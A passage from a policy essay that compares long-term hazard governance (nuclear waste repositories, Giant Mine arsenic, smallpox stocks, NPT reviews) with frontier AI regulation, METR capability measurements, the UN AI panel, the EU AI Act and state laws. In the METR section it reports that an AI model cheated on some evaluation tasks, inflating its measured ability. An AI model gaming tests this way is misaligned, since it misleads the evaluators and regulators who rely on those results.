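The Swedish reviews did less to settle the dispute over copper. Critics published their main experiments in 2007, and several more research programmes went through review before the safety authority and the environmental court gave their conflicting opinions in 2018. The government could approve each programme while asking for more research. The problem stayed under review, but nobody had to resolve it until SKB needed a licence.

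Posiva must reassess the safety of Onkalo, the Finnish repository it runs, at least every fifteen years, so there should be at least two reviews before the operating licence ends in 2070. STUK, the regulator, examines the results and can require changes or stop operations if it finds a danger. The reviews cover whether the repository is still safe given what people have learned, but not the choice of Olkiluoto as the site. None has taken place yet because the repository hasn't started operating.

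Under the Montreal Protocol, panels of independent experts report at least every four years on the ozone layer, the effects of its loss and the available substitutes. The treaty's members then consider whether their controls are adequate. In 1991 the scientists reported that ozone was thinning in spring and summer over the populated middle latitudes as well as over Antarctica. The following year the members brought forward the end of CFC production in developed countries from 2000 to 1996. The experts had no power over the treaty, but they presented their evidence just before a meeting that could act on it quickly, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. It also helped that substitutes were getting cheaper.

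### Giant Mine's frozen arsenic

Giant Mine, a former gold mine on the edge of Yellowknife in northern Canada, contains about 237,000 tonnes of arsenic trioxide dust, a poisonous by-product of roasting the ore. Its last major operator went bankrupt in 1999, leaving the federal government responsible for the dust. The dust dissolves in water and, unlike spent fuel, never becomes less toxic. To keep groundwater away from it, the government plans to freeze the rock around the underground chambers, using sealed tubes that carry heat up to the winter air without electricity.

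The government originally proposed to keep the dust frozen forever. In 2013, after public hearings, the region's environmental review board accepted freezing only as an interim solution, for at most 100 years. It also required continuous funding for research into a permanent solution, and an independent public review every 20 years of how well the freezing works and whether a better method exists. Full-scale work began in 2021, so the first review is due around 2041 and the 100-year limit ends around 2121.

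A separate Giant Mine Oversight Board, created by a 2015 agreement, monitors the project in the meantime. The federal and territorial governments, the city, the Yellowknives Dene First Nation, the North Slave Métis Alliance and a local campaign group each appoint one of its six directors. The board publishes its own assessments and manages the research into a permanent solution. It cannot order the project team to do anything, but the team must respond to its recommendations and explain why it rejects any of them.

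Most of the design remains untested. A trial that began in 2011 showed that the tubes could freeze the ground around one chamber, but nobody has run the full system for decades or carried out a 20-year review. Researchers have studied other methods, including turning the arsenic into glass, but have not shown that any would work safely on the whole stock.

The 100-year limit is also weaker than it looks, because if there is no better method by 2121, the only safe default will be to keep freezing, much as Germany will have to keep storing fuel when its storage licences run out. A similar promise failed at StocaMine, the French waste store, but Canada has at least backed its promise with research money and an interested board. The Netherlands has adopted reversibility as a principle for its nuclear waste but has no mechanism for carrying it out, according to Dekker and van Est.

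### The last smallpox virus

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). A vaccination campaign had eradicated it by 1980. The last known stocks of the virus are in freezers at two government laboratories, in Atlanta and near Novosibirsk, Russia. The World Health Organization (WHO) first planned to destroy them in 1993, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, and its member states have discussed the date at the annual World Health Assembly ever since.

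| Year | What the World Health Assembly did |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Decided to destroy the stocks in June 1999 |
| 1999 | Allowed research on them until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Extended this "temporary" retention without a fixed end |
| 2007 | Asked for a major review of the research in 2010 |
| 2011 | Reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed, but set no date and put off the discussion to 2014 |
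| 2014 | Set no date, while WHO planned an expert group on synthetic biology |
| 2016 | Asked for another review of research needs, for discussion in 2019 |
| 2019 | Discussed the question and set no date |
| 2024 | Noted that research should continue |

The extensions began with a plausible end point. In 1999 the Assembly asked a new group of experts to establish what research, if any, governments needed before they could agree on a date for destroying the smallpox virus stocks, as WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001) records. When the research was not going to finish by the 2002 limit, the Assembly extended it, in a resolution reprinted as the World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002). In 2011 Iran led the opposition to an American and Russian plan centred on 2016, MyJoyOnline reported, and the members agreed only to discuss the issue again in three years.

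The main argument for keeping the smallpox virus is that it helps researchers develop drugs. There are no smallpox patients to test drugs on, so researchers rely on laboratory and animal experiments, some of which use the live virus. The United States approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, in 2018. According to a later WHO progress report, member states have also credited the research with helping against mpox, a related disease that has caused two international emergencies since 2022. Undeclared virus may also exist elsewhere. In 2014, 16 old vials turned up in an American government facility, and six contained virus that could still infect people.

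The vials also support the opposite case, because they show how easily laboratories lose track of a pathogen. Janet Parker, the last person to die of smallpox, worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England, that was studying the virus in 1978. The People's Health Movement, a network of health campaigners that wants the stocks destroyed, also argued that the research sustains itself. In its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, the network said that the 2011 review had found the programme close to finished, yet the number and scope of projects were growing.

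WHO's advisers have partly agreed with them. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that in 2018 most members of its advisory committee thought nobody needed live virus to develop more vaccines, while they were split over diagnostic tests. Most wanted to keep it for work on antiviral drugs, especially a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat. The United States approved one, brincidofovir, in 2021. In November 2024 the committee still recommended developing more antivirals, after noting rare cases of resistance to tecovirimat among mpox patients. Resistance is a reasonable medical concern, but the recommendation again delayed the point at which the research would be finished.

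Synthetic biology has weakened the arguments both for destroying the smallpox virus and for keeping it. In 2016 the committee learned that scientists had built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from manufactured DNA. If a skilled laboratory could do the same with smallpox, destroying the two collections would remove less of the danger than it would have in 1993. Keeping them would also be less valuable, because scientists who urgently needed the virus could recreate it. Researchers published a nearly complete smallpox sequence in 1993, so the People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication* is mistaken in claiming that destruction in the 1990s would have prevented this risk because nobody had yet sequenced the virus.

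Keeping the smallpox stocks in 1999 looks like justified caution, because there was no approved drug and the experts had a defined job to do. Keeping them has since become harder to defend. The 2011 decision made destruction depend on research results "crucial" to public health without specifying those results, so the two sides never agreed on when the research should stop. The Assembly has neither carried out its decision to destroy the virus nor withdrawn that decision, which makes this a deadlock even if keeping the virus is the better policy. The deadlock persists largely because the United States and Russia hold the stocks, the Assembly can't force either to destroy them, and the stocks remain whenever a review is inconclusive.

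### Fifty years of treaty reviews

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have met about every five years since 1975 to review it. They agreed on a final document assessing the whole treaty at four of the eleven conferences, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. The 1995 conference made the treaty permanent but could not agree on how well members had kept to it. The other six produced no agreed text. In practice, a final document needs unanimous approval, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

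Reviews of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have corrected little even when they produced an agreed text. The 2000 text listed 13 steps towards disarmament, including support for the treaty limiting missile defences, which the United States left two years later. The 2010 text called for a conference in 2012 on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, but that conference never met. In 2015 the United States blocked the final text over a new proposal to hold it. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station.

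The 2026 NPT Review Conference lasted four weeks and ended on 22 May. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the eight-page draft forward for adoption. He said he could see there was no consensus for it, so no state had blocked its adoption. The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, according to diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The American delegation insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities.

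Before the talks failed, negotiators had removed expressions of concern about North Korea and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Even if they had agreed on a text, it would have required little action from anyone.

Viet called a third consecutive failure "disastrous for this regime". This may be too strong, since members recovered from the failure of 2005 to agree in 2010, but they had never failed three times in a row before. The design of the reviews is as much a weakness as the diplomacy. Governments review their own conduct, each review covers the whole treaty, and the treaty stays unchanged if they disagree. A government can therefore use its veto to protect its position on one region with little immediate consequence.

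Goodman concluded that the conferences can't ignore regional disputes but should not focus on them. A narrower agenda would make agreement easier. But Arab governments accepted the treaty's permanence in 1995 partly in return for the resolution on the Middle East, and they would reasonably object to dropping the subject.

### Checking safety or reopening the settlement

Inspections under the treaty continue whether or not the review conferences succeed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members have not diverted nuclear material to weapons, a much narrower question than whether the treaty's bargain is fair. Smallpox inspections are similarly narrow. WHO teams inspect both repositories every two years, most recently the American one in April and May 2026, according to WHO. Earlier inspections recommended improvements but found that the laboratories met international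 safety standards. Governments that want the virus destroyed and those that want it kept can all support guarding it properly, so these inspections avoid the dispute that stalls the Assembly.

Narrow reviews still depend on access. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported that Iran has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. Narrow reviews can also miss problems that nobody thought to check for. In *Two types of vigilance are essential to effective hazard management*, Goble, Bier and Renn distinguished watching for known warning signs from noticing surprises, and argued that the two require different habits and can interfere with each other. Atmospheric scientists had kept measuring one CFC after a treaty banned it, so they were able to report in 2018 that its emissions had been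 rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery.

A safety inspection also can't correct a decision that was wrong from the start. An inspector can confirm that smallpox samples are secure without asking whether anyone should keep them, and an inspector at Onkalo has no reason to ask whether Finland should have buried its spent nuclear fuel. Somebody needs the power to reopen such questions, but if they used it at every review, residents couldn't rely on anything they had agreed to. One way to limit this uncertainty is to check safety on a fixed schedule and reopen the larger decision only if a safety condition fails or a clearly better method appears.

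How often to reopen a settlement also depends on how people came to accept it. Yellowknife's residents inherited the arsenic, and the 20-year reviews give them a chance to get rid of it. Eurajoki's council agreed to a permanent repository, so a vote every 20 years on whether to keep it would put at risk the decision that made the project possible.

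## Does experience with nuclear waste apply to AI?

A review every 20 years suits the arsenic dust at Giant Mine because the dust will be just as poisonous at the next review. But frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, changes within months. The two hazards also differ in who holds them and who gains from them.

| | Nuclear waste | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Radioactivity falls over about 100,000 years | Companies produce more capable models within months |
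| Reversibility | Workers can move stored fuel, but retrieving it from a closed repository is slow and expensive | A company can switch off a model on its own computers, but nobody can recall every copy of a published one |
| Visibility | Solid material in known places, though a leak could take centuries to appear | Software that people can copy, with abilities that may appear only in tests or in use |
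| Who holds it | Utilities and governments, under licence | Mostly private companies |
| Who benefits | People who used the electricity, since the waste itself is a cost | Developers, users and governments, for as long as they use it |
| What a regulator can measure | Tonnes, heat, radiation and corrosion | Computing power, test results and reported incidents |

Spent fuel is a by-product that most of its owners would gladly give away. They and the people who fear it both want it contained, and they argue mainly about where. AI models, by contrast, are products that companies compete to make more capable, and governments want their own companies to win, so the people who control the hazard also want more of it.

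Waste companies can therefore share what they know. Finland adopted Sweden's canister design, and Sweden lost nothing by it. AI companies have more reason to keep secrets. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sent four researchers to the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that outside evaluators still depend on company policy for this kind of access.

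AI can also help produce more AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, based on a broad index of test scores. It also estimated that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. According to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement while the best evidence remains redacted.

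### What continues during a deadlock

When politicians can't agree on a nuclear waste repository, spent fuel usually stays in monitored stores, and running reactors add only about 2% a year to American stocks. Companies usually go on developing AI while politicians disagree about how to regulate it, because the law generally lets them build a more capable model without asking permission first.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown by all the leading developers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but that President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, did not. Anthropic itself finished training another internal model in September or October. A company that pauses on its own can resume whenever it chooses,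 and it risks falling behind any rival that continues.

This default gives developers bargaining power. A company content with the existing rules can reject every proposal to tighten them and lose nothing by waiting. During the deadlock, the AI systems those rules permit become more powerful.

Suppose instead that the law banned models above some level of ability until the legislature voted to allow them. The same disagreement would then prolong the ban. Developers would have to offer concessions to end the ban, and people content with it could refuse to lift it even after good evidence of safety had arrived. The public would lose the models' potential benefits, for example in medicine. Developers in other countries could also continue developing such models, which has no parallel in waste policy, since a country gains little when its neighbour fails to bury its fuel.

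Sweden's Stipulation Act of 1977 was close to such a ban, because it kept new reactors idle until their owners had a plan for the waste. In *What Fälldin Knew*, Sara Eson argued that AI companies should similarly have to show how they will deal with the consequences before they expand. Eson, who once worked for SKB, recalled a senior colleague there thanking Torbjörn Fälldin, the anti-nuclear prime minister behind the law, for the industry's survival, because having to plan for the waste had forced it to earn its legitimacy.

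One colleague's verdict is weak evidence. A ban on AI models would also need a clearer condition for lifting it than the Swedish law's "absolutely safe", one that both sides could recognise had been met. Otherwise a temporary ban could become permanent without anyone voting for that.

### How quickly a review goes out of date

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, gives a rough sense of how fast AI changes. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and has AI systems attempt the same ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the system succeeds half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon has an even chance at a task that would take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself doesn't necessarily work for that long.

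METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to each system's results. Its modelling note (METR, 2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a system that succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time only on one-hour tasks.

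Estimates of how fast the horizon grows depend on the starting year. The 2025 paper found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In a January update, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole series, 130.8 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. A common middle figure is four months. At that rate, the horizon doubles three times a year, so it grows 8-fold in one year and 512-fold in three.

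| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years | Time to grow 8-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 35-fold | 21 months |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 512-fold | 12 months |
| 89 days | 17-fold | About 5,000-fold | 9 months |

Sweden reviews its waste research every three years. If the time horizon of AI systems doubled every four months, a system that could manage one-hour tasks at one review would have successors that could manage 512-hour tasks, about three months of full-time work, at the next. Finland's nearly five-year review of Posiva's operating licence would have spanned 14 doublings. A regulator could also set its review interval by how much growth it is willing to miss. To review again before the horizon had grown 8-fold, it would have to return within a year if the doubling time were four months, but could wait 21 months if it were seven.

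This illustrates why intervals matter, but it isn't a forecast, because a past trend can slow or speed up. The length of a task also doesn't measure how dangerous it is. The measure has become less reliable for the newest systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

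METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

The trend may be more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of about two. It could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

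Other critics object to the tasks. Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that they are contrived, that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that the graph is therefore evidence of almost nothing about AI's wider effects. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evaluations with much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

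Records of real work give mixed evidence of AI progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that between March and October its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had on tasks half as long, which suggests that the length of task agents could complete at those success rates doubled in under seven months. But Naam calculated that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools. He also found that the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time had grown much more slowly since June than METR's trend would predict.

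The AI success rate a regulator should watch depends on the harm. An employer needs an AI system to be highly reliable before giving it a job, while an attacker who can try repeatedly may need it to succeed only once.

### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

Most comparisons between AI and nuclear technology concern weapons or power stations. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for articles and reports in English, and then followed up their references. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance, engaged properly with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. She sorted them into four problem areas:

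- **Early development.** These works study the first years of nuclear technology, including the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control that the Soviet Union rejected as a way to preserve American dominance. They warn against AI agreements that lock in one country's lead. Soviet spying on the atomic bomb project also suggests that a leading AI developer couldn't rely on secrecy to give it time for safety work.
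- **International security.** Some authors adapt nuclear deterrence and ask whether rivals could restrain each other by threatening to disable AI facilities. One model of a technology race found that spending on safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
- **International institutions.** Many proposals start from the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most analyses doubt that anyone could copy it for AI. Several recommend controlling advanced chips, much as inspectors control uranium and plutonium.
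- **Domestic safety regulation.** These works borrow from nuclear power and other risky industries. They suggest that developers should have to show in advance that risks are below a set limit, report incidents and carry liability for disasters.

According to Hatz, critics of the nuclear analogy argue that AI is software with uses across the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes too fast for inspectors to verify much. They add that governments don't agree on AI's dangers as they supposedly did on the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison still provides useful concepts and warnings against failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

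Her defence is reasonable, but her choice of works favours it, because a review of works that use nuclear history to make recommendations will mostly include writers who found that history useful. None of her four areas covers waste disposal, so the literature largely omits the part of nuclear policy that has to last longest.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the subject of nuclear waste by comparing AI with civilian nuclear power instead of weapons. It cites research finding that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japanese officials and companies complied with formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge" about safety. An AI company could do the same by running every required test and ignoring a worrying result that no rule covered.

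Historical work also weakens the claim that nuclear technology was easy to regulate because its peaceful and dangerous uses were plainly different. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, argued in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments had to negotiate the line between the two, and that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centered on disagreements about where it lay. Governments adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most effective ones. Röhrlich also calls it too simple to say that Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They took more than a decade after the war to build the first international nuclear authority.

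Nuclear waste policy has not had fixed lines either. Whether spent fuel counts as waste depends on whether a country plans to reprocess it, and the period covered by the American safety standard went from 10,000 years to a million after a court ruling. This weakens the objection that AI has no agreed line. Speed is still a problem, because a line that takes ten years to negotiate may be out of date by the time governments adopt it.

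### Lessons about trust, money and defaults

The lessons about trust apply best to AI because they concern how organisations behave. METR can criticise Anthropic but needs Anthropic's permission to see the evidence, much as New Mexico's scientists depended on money from the Department of Energy. A law guaranteeing access would help AI evaluators in the same way that protected funding would have helped the New Mexico scientists.

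The funding model for nuclear waste also applies to AI, although harm from an algorithm is diffuse and harder to measure than waste. Sweden charges a fee on each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity and revises it as cost estimates change. Its waste fund now holds about 83 billion kronor. Eson wants AI companies to pay for their consequences in a similar way. She concedes that measurement is harder for AI, but points out that governments already put a price on carbon emissions. That only partly answers the problem, because carbon emissions can also be measured. A levy that pays for inspectors would be simpler, because the government would only need to estimate the cost of the inspectors.

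What happens by default during a deadlock matters for AI as it does for nuclear waste, although the usual default is different. When deadlock lets an AI rule expire, the burden falls on people exposed to the risk if development becomes unrestricted, and on developers and users if a ban takes effect.

### Lessons that need changing

Fixed review intervals suit nuclear waste repositories because their copper and clay barriers change little between reviews. AI reviews would need a different trigger. A regulator could reopen its assessment when a new model passes a set level in tests or when a serious incident occurs, and by a fixed date if neither happens. But the regulator must be able to tell when a model has reached that level. The developer may hold the evidence, and the tests may no longer distinguish between the strongest models, so AI reviews need outside experts with access to the evidence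 and new tests as much as they need a shorter timetable.

Host consent is harder to adapt to AI. Eurajoki could accept or refuse a repository because its residents would live beside it. A town can refuse a data centre, but the people at risk from the models inside may live anywhere. Requiring host consent for AI would therefore lead to a dispute like the one in Cumbria over which councils counted as the host, but about countries instead.

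Refusal would also offer less protection with AI than with nuclear waste. When Malå turned SKB away, no waste went to Malå. If a country refuses to allow a dangerous model, someone abroad could still use the model in an attack that harms its people. National legislatures could consent to uses on their own territory, but risks that cross borders would need an agreement between governments.

### No single site

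The aim of sealing the hazard in one chosen place and leaving it alone does not transfer to AI, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run it wherever there are suitable computers. Several of the works Hatz reviewed recommend controlling advanced chips because they are the nearest physical equivalent to nuclear material and few companies make them. Those works acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that controlling them may not help once somebody has released the weights.

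A closed repository should need no maintenance, but AI would need oversight for as long as people used it. This makes institutional constancy more important for AI than for waste, and harder to achieve.

### The case against the comparison

Both sides at Yucca Mountain agreed that spent fuel was dangerous and had to go somewhere. There is no such agreement about AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears human extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who sees regulation as the greater danger; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which is concerned with harm to marginalised people today. MIRI would want a regulator to watch for loss of control, DAIR would want it to watch for discrimination, and Andreessen would prefer not to have one. Calling AI a hazard like nuclear waste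 takes a side in that dispute and makes a contested risk seem as well established as one that instruments can detect.

The analogy can also support almost any conclusion. Where AI resembles nuclear technology, a writer can recommend what worked, and where it differs, the writer can call the difference a lesson, as Hatz does. If no finding could count against the comparison, it provides little evidence. Nuclear history also happened only once, and people choose episodes from it knowing how they ended. Medicines and aircraft may be closer comparisons, because their makers also compete to improve a useful product and regulators have to judge new versions continually.

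These objections defeat any argument that AI needs an institution simply because nuclear technology had one. They are weaker against claims about how public bodies stall. Congress could withhold an AI regulator's yearly funding as it did Yucca Mountain's, and a government could block appointments to an AI body as the United States did at the World Trade Organization. People who reject the nuclear comparison entirely can still test such claims against existing AI institutions.

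## Have AI institutions kept to their decisions so far?

AI institutions are too young to show whether they can keep to their decisions for decades. Anthropic adopted its safety policy in September 2023, the European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and the United Nations agreed to create a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Their records can only show how promises hold up in the first few years, when a deadline arrives before anyone is ready or a rival catches up.

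| Arrangement | Who appoints | Term | Money | Powers | Scheduled review | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | 3 years | Existing UN resources and donations | Publishes reports | Assembly may decide on its future in 2027–28 | Not specified |
| UN Global Dialogue | Assembly's president picks two co-chairs | One annual meeting | Same as the panel | Discussion only | Same as the panel | Co-chairs still write a summary |
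| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | European Commission runs its own AI Office | Permanent | EU budget | Fines, and orders to withdraw a model from the EU market | Yearly checks, with wider reports from 2028 | Existing law and dates stand |
| New York's RAISE Act | Governor picks the regulator's head, and voters elect the attorney general | None fixed for the regulator, 4 years for the attorney general | The regulator's budget | Fines | Yearly reports | Existing law stands |
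| US–China dialogue | Each government | None | Each government | Exchange of views and warnings | None announced | Each country keeps its own policy |

### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and shorter briefs on particular themes. The panel's mandate excludes military AI.

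Governments created the panel without a vote, but not all of them accepted its members. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed its 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American objection did not block the appointments, because the Assembly can decide by majority. At the World Trade Organization, an American objection to new judges was enough to leave the appeal court without any.

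Funding is a weaker point. Under the resolution, the panel has no budget of its own, and the Secretary-General must support it from existing resources. Governments, companies and foundations can donate if the donations are public. The UN has been short of cash for years, partly because the United States, its largest contributor, pays late.

The resolution also sets no rule for adopting reports. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, governments approve the main summary line by line and by consensus. This process is slow and lets any government press for softer wording, but every government has accepted the final text. The AI panel can publish without government approval, so no government can block a finding, but none has endorsed one either. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI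 Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

The panel has worked quickly so far. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue was due to open in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to regulate AI but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

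The panel's first thematic report, on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), went further. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*, it urged governments to introduce protections now, before researchers can explain exactly how such systems might go wrong. This advice comes close to exceeding the panel's "non-prescriptive" mandate. A government that dislikes it can object at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Assembly will review the panel and the Dialogue at that session and may decide whether they should continue.

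The resolution does not say what happens if the Assembly makes no decision. The panel could probably carry on until the first members' terms end in early 2029, but it would then have no members unless the Assembly appointed some. Israel's commission for future generations ended in much the same way.

Participants in the Dialogue have had little to disagree about, because it meets for at most two days a year and makes no decisions. They will have more to disagree about in 2027, when its co-chairs must consult governments to find "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance.

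The UN has kept to its decisions on AI, but those decisions required very little of any government. Secretary-General António Guterres wants much more from governments. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked them to set up a framework for managing AI risks by next year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to persuade them. President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

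### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act requires more, and its timetable has already slipped. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets separate rules for general-purpose models. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for loans. Their makers must manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the systems.

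The Act provides for its own revision. Every year the European Commission must consider whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. It can add or remove high-risk uses itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object, a small-scale example of adoption unless rejected. The Commission must also report on several wider questions, including how well supervision works, by August 2028, and on the Act as a whole by August 2029. It must then repeat both reports every four years.

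The first major change came from a separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, rather than from any of these reviews. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties were due to start. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The law also added a ban on using AI to create child sexual abuse material or intimate imagery of people without their consent.

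There were good practical reasons to wait. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow, which were due in 2025. The Commission had missed its February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk, and several governments had not named the authorities that would enforce the rules. If the rules had started on time, companies would not have known what compliance required, and in some countries they would have had no authority to ask. The Act's other duties, including those for general-purpose models, stayed in place.

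The case against the delay is that it benefited people who had helped to cause it. Industry experts sit on the committees that write the standards, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. Companies that prepared on time gained nothing from doing so. People who might lose a job or a loan because of a faulty system must wait up to 16 months longer for protection. The next date is also less believable because the EU moved this one in the final week.

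The duties would have started by default if the legislators had failed to agree, which formally favoured the rules. But officials had left so much undone that few governments wanted the duties to start, so the side asking for delay had the better bargaining position.

The postponement was probably the right choice by the summer of 2026. But it set a poor precedent, because nobody responsible for the late standards or guidance faced any consequences. The Commission had first proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. Legislators preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but leave them with the same choice if the standards are late again. A second postponement in 2027 would make the delays look much more like deadlock than correction.

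### State laws and the White House accord

The United States has no general law on frontier AI, so states have written their own. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature passed the changes she had negotiated in 2026. The act covers companies that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator oversees the companies. Developers had to register from November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

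The bill legislators passed in June 2025 was tougher. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. The negotiated version removed that ban and cut the fines. These changes made the law easier to sign and brought it close to California's, which large developers already had to follow. But New York gave up its only power to stop a release before it had ever used that power.

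California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It too relies on published safety plans, incident reports and fines. From 2027 the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including the computing power threshold above which a model is covered. Frequent review is sensible because such thresholds quickly become outdated. The legislature can ignore the advice, in which case the old definitions stay.

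Another Californian proposal, SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the attorney general license private organisations to set safety standards and certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. The private organisations could update their standards faster than a legislature can amend a law, but they would depend on developers for business, and a developer could look for the most lenient one. The scheme would therefore depend on how readily the attorney general, an elected official, withdrew licences.

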